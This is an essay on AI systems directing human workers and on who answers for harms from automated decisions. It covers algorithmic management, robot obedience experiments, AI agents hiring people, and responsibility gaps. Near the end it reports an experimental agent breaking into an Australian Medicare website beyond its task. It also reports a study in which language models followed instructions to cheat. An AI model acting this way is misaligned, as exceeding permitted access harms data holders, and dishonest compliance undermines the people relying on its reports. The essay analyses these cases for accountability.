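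Lazar judges the use of power by what it is for, how it is exercised and who exercises it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Google and Apple designed the protocol that contact-tracing apps needed to work properly on most phones. They chose a design that protected privacy better but could not support health workers' own contact tracing. Lazar thinks public health authorities should have made the decision, even if the companies balanced privacy and health correctly. This is close to Estlund's point, but here the people who may lack authority are the software's designers.

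If the crews agreed to follow the software when they took the job, that may settle the matter between them and the service, but the patients did not agree to it. Lazar's earlier paper, *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), argues that consent to private digital power has limited force when that power burdens third parties, because nobody has the authority to accept those burdens for them. It also argues that refusing is not a reasonable alternative if it means giving up digital life altogether.

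### Whether a thing can be a superior

The political philosopher Niko Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that people have a claim not to be placed below another person in a social hierarchy. A servant with a kind and competent master can still complain of being his inferior. Drawing on Kolodny's earlier work, Lazar argues that power exercised through AI can likewise leave people in unequal relations, however well the powerful treat them.

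Kolodny's idea can also support the opposite conclusion. If the complaint is about having another *person* as a superior, someone directed by a machine may have less to complain about. Jean-Jacques Rousseau similarly held in *Émile* (1762) that dependence on things doesn't harm freedom in the way that dependence on other people does. Adams notes that a smoker whom a stranger orders to stop may ask, "Just who do you think you are?" Few people would ask a smoke alarm that question. A paramedic might find it easier to follow instructions on a screen than orders from a dispatcher who enjoys giving them.

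An employer who replaces a supervisor with software usually keeps the power to decide what workers must do. The workers have lost one superior but still have another, whom they may never meet. They may feel less humiliated because they can't see who is in charge, but that doesn't make them that person's equals. Kolodny's concern would therefore count in favour of the software only if the employer had also given up some of that power, for example by giving the workers a say in its rules.

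If no person controlled the machine, there might be no human superior to complain about. The political theorist Philip Pettit would still object, because he defines freedom as a condition in which no agent has the power to interfere arbitrarily in a person's life, whether or not the agent uses that power. Rost notes that, on this definition, people would be unfree under a perfectly benevolent superintelligence that they couldn't effectively challenge.

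The comparison with wind and smoke alarms also creates a problem for anyone who claims that machines have a right to be obeyed. Being directed by a machine is less demeaning the more the machine resembles the wind, but nobody has a duty to obey the wind. If the machine could make demands of people and hold them to account, as Darwall thinks a commander must, it would be much more like a person, and taking its orders could be demeaning in the way that taking a person's can be.

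## Taking orders from software: what happens to the people who do

Millions of people take instructions from software at work, whether or not they have a duty to obey it. A ride-hailing driver may go months without speaking to a manager, because an app assigns her passengers, tracks her performance and can lock her out. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues introduced the term "algorithmic management" for this arrangement in *Working with Machines* (2015), which drew on interviews with 21 Uber and Lyft drivers.

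### How software directs a worker

When a passenger requested a ride, the app used by the drivers Lee studied picked one of them and gave her about 15 seconds to accept. She could decline, but the request worked more like a command than an offer, because the company tracked how often she declined and a driver who did so too often could lose her account.

The app also influences where and how long she works. It raises fares where passengers outnumber drivers, but some drivers in Lee's study ignored this because fares could fall before they arrived. Noam Scheiber reported in *How Uber Uses Psychological Tricks to Push Its Drivers' Buttons* (2017) that drivers who tried to log off saw a message saying they were just short of an earnings target and asking if they were sure.

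After each ride the passenger rates the driver from one to five stars. At the time of Lee's study, a driver whose average fell below about 4.6 risked losing her account. If 90 of her last 100 passengers gave her five stars and the other 10 gave her one, her average was exactly 4.6. A driver who got four stars from everybody was well below the threshold. Passengers therefore do much of a supervisor's work, often without realising it, and they can mark a driver down for heavy traffic or a foreign accent. Companies call dismissal "deactivation", and a driver may find out about it when she can no longer log in.

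In a warehouse, a scanner or screen shows a picker which item to collect next and where to find it. The system counts how many items she handles in an hour and how long she goes between scans. Colin Lecher's *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (2019) included a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon said that its system generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon had dismissed about 300 people at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year for working too slowly. The company said that supervisors could override the system. That puts it at about level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts unless a person stops it in time.

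Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin reviewed research on software that manages workers in *Algorithms at Work* (2020). They found that it directs, evaluates and disciplines workers, as supervisors always have, and does each in two ways. It directs them by restricting what they can see or do, as when an app hides a passenger's destination from the driver, and by recommending what to do next. It evaluates them by recording their behaviour and by collecting ratings. It disciplines them by replacing those who fall behind and by rewarding those who do well.

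Factory owners also used machinery to control people, but an assembly line moved at one speed for everybody, and the workers could see how fast it was going. Software can give each picker a different target and change it during her shift without her knowing why. Workers still find ways around the software. One of Lee's drivers wanted to rest but would have lost an hourly bonus if he logged off, so he parked among other drivers' cars and let the app send the requests to them.

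The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has the best international figures on how widely firms use software to manage workers. Its *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers. In the United States, 90% said their firms used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and in Japan it was 40%.

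These figures are high partly because the OECD counted any firm that used at least one of 15 tools, and a program that draws up the weekly rota was enough. Only 14% of firms used software to sanction poor performance. Many of the workers counted are therefore more like an office worker whose shifts appear in an app than an Amazon picker. American firms used many more of the tools than others did, and more than three-quarters of American managers said their firms had at least ten. The survey didn't ask workers, but among managers who used such software, 28% saw a problem with unclear accountability for wrong decisions and 27% with being unable to follow its logic.

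### Obeying a robot

A driver obeys an app partly because she needs the money, so her behaviour can't show whether people would obey a machine that had no hold over them. Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, tested this at the University of Manitoba with a milder version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. They asked participants to change the endings of image file names from "jpg" to "png" by hand, and kept giving them more files. For some participants the experimenter, Jim, was a 27-year-old man, and for others he was a humanoid robot 58 cm tall, according to Discover's *Apparently we all welcome our new robot overlords* (2014). The robot had a high-pitched voice, and a hidden operator controlled it. Participants knew they could leave, but when they tried to stop, Jim urged them to continue.

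Twelve of the 14 people with the human experimenter (86%) carried on with the pointless task for the full 80 minutes. The small robot had less influence, but 6 of the 13 people with it (46%) also carried on to the end. Some people argued with the robot and then did as it said. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that others assumed it had malfunctioned, or treated a person as the real authority behind it.

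The percentages are rough because the groups were so small, and two more people obeying the robot would have raised its figure to 62%. But *Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) reported further experiments in which, again, about half of participants continued after saying they wanted to stop. Neither the robot's body nor how autonomous it seemed had a detectable effect, and the researchers suspected that its apparent authority mattered more.

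That authority may have belonged to the university. People who volunteer for an experiment expect the researchers to have a reason for what they ask, so a participant who obeys Jim may think she is helping a scientist. She also risked nothing worse than boredom. The results can't show whether a warehouse worker would climb an unsafe shelf because a robot told her to, or whether people would still take a small robot seriously after six months. Young and Cormier (2014), in *Can robots be managers, too?*, concluded only that robots may eventually do some of a manager's simpler tasks.

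### Whose act it feels like

People who do harm under orders often say that it didn't feel like their own doing. Emilie Caspar and colleagues tested whether this could be true in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016). In each pair of volunteers, one could press a key to take a little money from the other or give her a painful electric shock, in return for a small payment. In some rounds the one pressing the keys chose freely, and in others the experimenter told her which key to press. Each press produced a tone a fraction of a second later, and she estimated the delay.

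People tend to judge the delay before the tone as shorter when they have caused the tone by a voluntary action. Psychologists call this *intentional binding* and use it as an indirect measure of the *sense of agency*, the feeling of being the author of an act. Volunteers who acted under orders judged the delay to be longer than did those who chose freely, though by less than a tenth of a second. Their brains also responded less strongly to the tone.

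In Zeynep Barlas's *When Robots Tell You What to Do* (2019), participants pressed keys that they, another person or a humanoid robot had chosen. Being told what to press lowered participants' ratings of how much control they had. It also weakened intentional binding, the tendency to perceive an action and its result as closer together in time. The effect was about the same for the robot as for the person, so the reduced sense of control seems to come from not choosing the action oneself.

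However, a small experiment can easily miss a moderate difference, and these participants were only making tones and pictures appear. The measure is also in dispute. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues found a similar shortening of the perceived delay when people merely watched a virtual hand press a button. Barlas's participants also reported having less control, which is easier to interpret. Neither measure can show whether a picker who follows a scanner for eight hours a day comes to feel less in control of her work. A person who feels less like the author of an action is no less responsible for it.

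### Agents that hire people

Drivers and pickers work for companies that chose the software. Since early 2026, AI agents have also tried to hire people themselves, for tasks that software can't do. The best-known marketplace for this is RentAHuman, which the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched in February 2026. Workers list their skills, location and hourly rate. An agent can search these profiles or advertise a task, such as photographing a shop or collecting a parcel. After finishing the task, the worker sends proof, and the requester releases the payment, which the site has been holding.

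Far more people signed up than there was work for. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reports that soon after the launch the site claimed about 81,000 workers and 80 active agents, or roughly a thousand workers per agent. On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, Liteplo claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks, or four cents per user. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles but does not give the number of completed tasks.

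In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, outside researchers Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected 303 job listings from the site on 20 February. Requesters had posted 99 of them through channels meant for software, though people can use those channels too. The site labelled 300 of the 303 requesters "human", including all 99 who used the software channels, so applicants could not reliably tell whether they would be working for a person or for software. The listings had received 50,953 applications. The site showed 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those had no record of a hire.

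People who tried RentAHuman found little paid work. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page for a listing and sent a screenshot, but the requester never accepted his application or paid him. The title of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) implies that a reporter looked for work there for two days and earned nothing.

By 31 May the site had more listings, but it was unclear whether it had more work. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) found 980 listings on RentAHuman and one on a competitor. Requesters had cancelled 531 of the 981. Removing self-promotion and other posts that offered no task left 779. Only 72 of these had a label linking the requester to an agent or bot, and they were posted under 20 names. Three-quarters of the 72 were requests for something in the physical world, compared with 45% of the listings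 from requesters labelled human.

The advertisements also show what this work might be like. Of the 779 listings, 37% asked for photographs as proof and 31% for something that identified the worker. Requesters labelled as agents asked for repeated checks more often than those labelled human, but the difference reversed when YeckehZaare left out one name that accounted for many of the listings. The study couldn't show how many people had completed a task, what they earned or whether an AI had really decided to hire anyone.

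Agents had the same trouble on an established site. In March 2026 Hayden Brown, the chief executive of the freelance marketplace Upwork, said that a small number of clients' agents were opening accounts and trying to post jobs there. She said "they're not very good at it today", because they didn't understand the work well enough to describe it (Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), in *Upwork's CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*). These agents were trying to finish tasks that people had given them, so a freelancer who accepts such a job works for a client she may never hear from, through an agent that may have misunderstood what the client wanted.

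### A shop with an AI manager

One AI agent has managed employees for months. In April 2026 the start-up Andon Labs gave Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude, a $100,000 budget and told it to open a shop in San Francisco and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired two people. It didn't tell applicants at the start of their interviews that their boss would be an AI, and it failed to schedule anyone for opening day, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

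In August Andon Labs announced that Luna, an AI store manager, had dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs had to tell Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. According to *And finally… misanthropic* (Scottish Legal News), Luna then recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after more prompting. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

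Andon Labs believed this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee, though it admitted that it "had to remind her to act" (The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026)). But Luna, the AI boss, only made a recommendation, and Amazon's much simpler software had been generating dismissals for years. The difference was that Luna used a language model to discuss an individual's case. The shop's staff also had unusual protection, because Andon Labs was their legal employer and guaranteed their pay. Even so, Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers called the experience of an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting".

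### The reverse centaur

The Canadian writer Cory Doctorow calls a person who serves as a machine's helper a *reverse centaur*. Kasparov's centaurs, chess players who used computers to play better, had a person as the head and a machine as the body, and Doctorow's term swaps the two. *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* (2025) describes an Amazon delivery driver whose van is full of cameras that track where she looks and report her if she breaks the rules. She is there because the van can't drive itself or carry a parcel to the door.

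Doctorow's image, which makes the position sound plainly bad, combines several possible complaints. One is the pace of work. In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee reported in *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* that an internal Amazon study had linked faster work to injuries, and that the company had rejected changes the study recommended. Amazon disputed the report. An exhausting pace is a serious harm, but even if a company halved the target, the picker would still be taking orders from the scanner.

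Another complaint is that the picker has no discretion. Her scanner dictates the item, the shelf and the time allowed, which leaves her almost nothing to decide. The ambulance crew in the earlier example also has to go where the dispatch software sends it, but the paramedics still do the work that needs their training, examining the patient and deciding on treatment. Wiener's complaint about chaining a man to an oar applies to the picker's job, however gentle the instructions are. Some people would accept such a job anyway, because it leaves them free to think about something else.

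A warehouse worker who takes orders from a scanner may have nobody to argue with. If a pallet blocks an aisle, a supervisor can see it, while the system may record only that she was slow. But a supervisor who can't change the target is no more use to her than the scanner. She needs somebody who will listen and can change the result, and some laws now try to guarantee this.

Doctorow cares most about whose interests the machine serves. Suppose a runner sets her watch to beep whenever she falls behind her target marathon pace. The pace is painful, the watch leaves her no discretion and she can't argue with it. Nobody would call her a reverse centaur, because she chose the target for her own purposes and can switch the watch off. A warehouse picker's target serves her employer, and she may lose her job if she ignores it. She might have less reason to object if the pickers owned the warehouse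 and had voted for the target, although anyone who had voted against it would still have to keep up.

Ownership can't be the whole explanation either. An owner might pay pickers well, set an easy pace and share the profits, yet have them do nothing all day but follow arrows on a screen. The pickers would be treated fairly but would hardly use their own judgement. The delivery driver is badly off because all four complaints apply to her at once, and fixing one, such as by slowing the pace, may not fix the others.

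### Whether a human boss is better

Many workers would gladly swap their manager for a program. Human managers sometimes give the best shifts to their friends, lose their tempers or harass people. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (2022), by Bing Bai and colleagues, describes a 15-day experiment in a warehouse belonging to the Chinese company Alibaba. Some pickers received their lists of items from a machine and others from a person. Those assigned work by the machine thought the process much fairer and picked about 16% to 18% more.

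People may also object less to surveillance when software does it. In *Humans Judge, Algorithms Nudge* (2021), Roshni Raveendhran and Nathanael Fast found that people were more willing to have their behaviour tracked when only technology was involved, because they worried less about being judged. Both findings fit the suggestion that orders from a machine can be less demeaning than orders from a person. But Alibaba's machine only assigned work, and the pickers might have viewed it less favourably if it had also reported them for being slow.

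Consistency also has a drawback for workers. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the late employee much sooner than Luna did. But Luna was lenient partly because it had lost track of its own policy, and a better program would not make that mistake. Human supervisors sometimes overlook a rule on purpose. A supervisor who knows that a picker's child is in hospital can pretend not to notice a slow afternoon. A company could program its software to make the same allowance, but the picker would probably have to report her child's illness to get it, and the company would have to decide in advance how much leniency to allow.

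## Responsibility: whether a person must answer for the decision

A supervisor who overlooks a picker's slow afternoon may have to explain herself to her own boss. She can defend the decision as kindness if the picker was a worried parent, but she may lose her job if she was only favouring a friend. Software that makes the same allowance might print a reason for it, but reprimanding the software would be pointless. Many people think a person must stay in charge of important decisions because software can't answer for what it decides.

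This argument doesn't depend on people deciding better than software, so more accurate software wouldn't refute it. But even if someone must answer for a decision, it doesn't follow that the same person must make it. A dog's owner answers for a bite she didn't choose. Similarly, a company could let software make every decision and name someone to answer for the results, as long as it is fair to make her answer for choices that weren't hers.

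### How a responsibility gap arises

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually set two conditions for blaming someone for a harm. The person must have had enough control over what happened, and must have known, or been able to know, what their action might lead to. A driver who has his first seizure at the wheel fails the control condition. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabeled the bottle fails the knowledge condition.

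Suppose a bank's program updates itself every night from the latest repayments. One night it starts refusing people who have recently changed their phone number, because a few of them have defaulted. A woman who changed hers to escape a violent husband loses the loan she needed for a deposit on a flat. The engineers wrote the learning method but not the rule about phone numbers. The directors have never heard of the rule, and the loan officer sees only the word "refuse". A *responsibility gap* seems to follow:

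1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, that it might happen.
2. Some learning systems cause harms that nobody controlled or could have foreseen.
3. The systems are not to blame either, because they are not moral agents.
4. So nobody is to blame for some of the harms that learning systems cause.

Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which was about learning machines in general. He thought society would have to stop using such machines or accept that the usual ways of assigning responsibility sometimes fail. Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that kills soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and the commander who sent it out couldn't predict which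 targets it would choose. Punishing the weapon makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a war is just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

Nobody is to blame when lightning kills a hiker, and few people find that philosophically troubling. The bank's refusal is different because a person would normally have to answer for such an act, and because the bank makes money from the program.

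### Whether designers and deployers can answer

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility takes several forms. People can ask someone for her reasons, judge the character her conduct reveals, or demand that she make amends, and one of these can be appropriate when another is not. Even if nobody at the bank deserves punishment, the woman can ask the directors why they let a program rewrite its own rules overnight.

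The directors also knew more than the argument for the gap implies. They could not have predicted the rule about phone numbers, but anyone who buys a learning program should know that such programs sometimes pick up bad rules. If the program wrongly refuses one applicant in 10,000 for an absurd reason, a bank with a million applications can expect about 100 such refusals, though it can't predict whom they will affect. The bank chose that risk. If it could have cheaply tested each night's new rules before using them, it is to blame for not doing so.

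Courts often take a similar view. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's advice. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812.

But someone can owe compensation without being to blame. Some laws make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful, because it profits from the product and can insure against the cost. If the bank tested its program thoroughly and the risk was worth taking, perhaps nobody is to blame for the refusal, but the bank could still owe the woman an explanation and some money. Tigard's reply therefore leaves a few cases in which nobody deserves blame, but far fewer than Matthias feared.

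Responsibility is hard to assign in practice when many people each played a small part. Karpova (2025), in *Algorithmic Authority and Moral Responsibility*, proposes dividing it among designers, deployers, users and regulators according to how well each could foresee the harm and intervene. This is fairer than blaming the loan officer alone. But the bank and the software company can still blame each other, since the bank knew its customers and the company knew its program. Karpova acknowledges the question of whether responsibility spread this widely keeps its moral weight. The woman needs either the bank or the company to take her complaint before they settle how to divide the responsibility.

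### Gaps other than blame

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that the debate has focused too much on blame. They distinguish the *culpability gap*, where there is no one to blame, from three other gaps.

In a *moral accountability gap*, people can't explain their own part in what happened. The loan officer can tell the woman that the computer refused her, but he can't give her a reason that he understands and is prepared to defend. People often reconsider what they did when they have to explain it, and he loses that opportunity too.

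A *public accountability gap* arises when citizens can't get an explanation from officials. If a city used the program to allocate council flats, councillors might not be able to tell voters why it had rejected an applicant, and voters then couldn't judge whether the councillors had done their job.

An *active responsibility gap* exists before anything goes wrong. The people who build and use a system may not see preventing harm as their job, or may lack the skill or motivation to do it. An engineer at the software company might think fairness is the bank's job, while the bank assumes the engineers have taken care of it.

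Paying the woman closes none of these gaps. The bank could settle every complaint and still have nobody who knows why the program refused people or considers it their job to find out. But a bank could remove most of the danger by giving an engineer that job, even if philosophers never agreed on whom to blame for the remaining refusals.

### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful human control* is a proposal for designing systems so that these gaps don't arise. According to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons, and there is no definition that everyone accepts. Diplomats at the United Nations took up the phrase the next year because both supporters and critics of autonomous weapons could endorse it, which was easier while its meaning was vague.

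Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from the theory of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an act if it comes from a process in her that responds to reasons and that she has made her own. A system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions:

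- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in its design or use is in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a human operator. A lift can meet both without one, but a system whose operator approves every action may fail to meet them if she doesn't understand what she is approving.

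A fatal accident shows how the conditions work. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, who was behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, was looking down at her phone shortly before the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software classed her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside marked crossings. Once it recognised an emergency, it delayed hard braking for one second, as the designers had intended, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking while its own software was driving.

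The car failed the tracking condition. Everyone involved had an overriding reason not to hit people, wherever they crossed, but the software responded to that reason only where its designers expected pedestrians. The one-second delay reflected a human reason, the wish to avoid needless braking, but gave it too much weight.

The crash traces back to people at Uber, even though the car was not under meaningful human control. Vasquez must have realised that people would hold her responsible if she missed something, but she was in a poor position to know how the software would classify a woman with a bicycle. Uber's managers and engineers could have known both. They had designed the delay and had decided to put one person in each test car instead of two, as before. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and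 received three years' probation.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a position like Vasquez's a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a person with limited control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

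One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve that should have closed stuck open, and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but the light only showed whether the system had sent power to the valve. Because of this and other misleading readings, they cut back the emergency cooling. Early accounts emphasised the operators' errors, although the panel had given them a false picture of the reactor.

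Her other main case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the plane into a stall from which they never recovered. News reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish points out that automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them when they most needed that practice.

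To call Vasquez a moral crumple zone is to say that her share of the blame was out of proportion to her share of control. She may still have done something wrong, since she could have watched the road, and an attentive driver might have braked in time. People seem inclined to put more of the blame on the human even when nobody has a company to protect. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame for imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control and both erred. Participants blamed the machine less.

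A company can also profit from having a person oversee its software, because it can assure regulators that a human is in charge and blame that person in court.

### Rules that require a human

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. Some prohibit software from making decisions entirely alone, some require that officials be free to depart from a recommendation, and others call for "meaningful" human involvement, for instance by requiring officials to understand the algorithm.

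Green objects that these policies assume people can correct an algorithm's mistakes, when the evidence suggests they mostly can't. He thinks the policies can make things worse, because adding a reviewer lets an agency adopt a faulty algorithm it would otherwise struggle to justify. If the algorithm harms people, the agency can blame the reviewer.

He would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the agency could go ahead. This would shift some of the burden from the official who has ninety seconds for each file to the people who choose the system.

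Later experiments mostly support Green's doubts. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates. People without AI advice chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate, but those whose AI strongly favoured one group chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. Similarly, the doctors in the heart-sound experiment rarely noticed that their software had begun to fail.

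Oversight may still work despite these findings. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that an overseer needs the power to change what the system does, adequate information about it, self-control and the right intentions. The first two are close to the conditions for blame, so an institution that gives a reviewer enough control and knowledge to do the job also makes it fairer to blame her when she does it badly.

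Being answerable may make people more careful. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the aid more carefully and made fewer errors than students who had to answer for other things or for nothing. The task was artificial, but the result suggests that the effect depends on what people must answer for.

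### Cheating through a machine

Delegation can also make it easier for people to do what they would be ashamed to do themselves. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). In the basic task, people watched die rolls and reported the numbers, earning more money for higher numbers. They could therefore profit by lying, and nobody would punish them for it.

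When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine, and the researchers varied how these people instructed it. About 75% of those who wrote explicit rules, such as "if the roll is two, report two", were honest, compared with roughly half of those who chose the examples the machine would learn from. Among those who set a dial that ran from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, only 12% to 16% chose complete honesty. The pattern was similar when people could choose whether to delegate.

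A person who writes "if the roll is two, report six" has plainly ordered a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that she only expressed a preference and the machine worked out the rest. Some participants may not have thought of the dial as an instruction to lie, and the sums were small. But managers set such goals all the time, and one who tells an agent to increase sales can be just as vague about the means.

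In further studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a language model or for another person. They didn't consistently ask the model to cheat more than they asked the person. The main difference was that human agents refused to cheat fully much more often than the models did, even though obeying would have earned them money. Warnings built into the system reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The most effective warnings explicitly prohibited the particular kind of cheating.

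A human assistant who might have to answer for a lie has a reason to refuse to tell it. An organisation that replaces its clerks with AI agents loses many small chances for someone to refuse, most of which it never wrote into a job description. Better-trained models could refuse too, so this advantage of employing people may not last. For now, it is one of the better practical reasons to have people who must answer for decisions at more than one point in the chain.

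### When a gap might be welcome

Escaping blame is sometimes reasonable. Danaher, who worried that automation would make people passive, defends some responsibility gaps in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). In a tragic choice, a person does wrong in some respect whatever she decides. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it may choose as well as anyone could, yet feel for years that she failed the patient who died.

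Danaher describes three ways of coping with such choices. People can pretend there was a right answer and nothing to regret, which is dishonest. They can insist that someone take full responsibility, which may place a heavy and partly undeserved burden on that person. Or they can delegate the choice. Handing it to another person only moves the burden, but handing it to a machine may remove some of it. He doesn't think this justifies every responsibility gap, and he recognises that delegation also has drawbacks.

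A hospital could get much of the same relief without a responsibility gap. If a committee published rules for allocating ventilators and a nurse or program applied them, no doctor would have to choose between two patients. The committee would still have to answer for the rules, such as whether they count a patient's age. Danaher's argument is strongest for the doctor at the bedside and much weaker for the people who choose the rules, because they usually have time to think, can share the burden with colleagues, and know that patients and their families will want an explanation.

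### Who answered for the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent was an internal model without the safeguards that public models usually have. It had been given the task of researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it turned to the Medicare portal, where it retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

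OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach. It used an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it a week after that.

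The breach resembles a typical responsibility gap, because nobody had told the agent to hack anything and no employee could have watched billions of runs. But people at OpenAI had decided to run the agent without the usual safeguards and let it reach outside websites. They also decided when to tell Australia and chose to write to a public inbox, and no machine shares the blame for those choices. A company's handling of a failure is often easier to judge than the failure itself, because it involves ordinary decisions by people who know what happened.

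At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for models that had accessed government sites "in ways they were not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that Kwon called the breach accidental and admitted that the company's response had not been good enough. He promised immediate notice of future breaches and a review of agents' activity back to November 2025.

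Kwon's answers partly closed the public accountability gap, because elected politicians could question him openly. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government had learned of the breach from OpenAI, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged they could choose whether to notify anyone. But if a company chooses not to, Parliament can't summon anyone to explain the breach unless it learns of it some other way.

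Nobody had faced criminal charges by November. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had said in September that the inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could be charged, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). The federal police later said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government instead planned measures including a regulator, compulsory reporting and possibly a new offence for companies that develop a harmful AI model and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

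Such an offence would narrow the culpability gap by making a company answer for neglecting reasonable precautions. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone intended or foresaw a particular break-in. The law already treats a person who leaves a loaded gun on a playground in much the same way.

### Taking responsibility

Kwon didn't run the agent, and probably nobody thought he had personally broken into the portal. He answered because he held an office in the company that did. Maximilian Kiener argues in *Can we Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022) that people can take on this kind of responsibility even where none existed before, much as making a promise creates an obligation. Kiener means *answerability*, a duty to explain and respond to the people affected by the harm. He rejects the stronger proposal that a commander could agree in advance to accept blame and punishment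 for whatever an autonomous weapon does, because agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person guilty.

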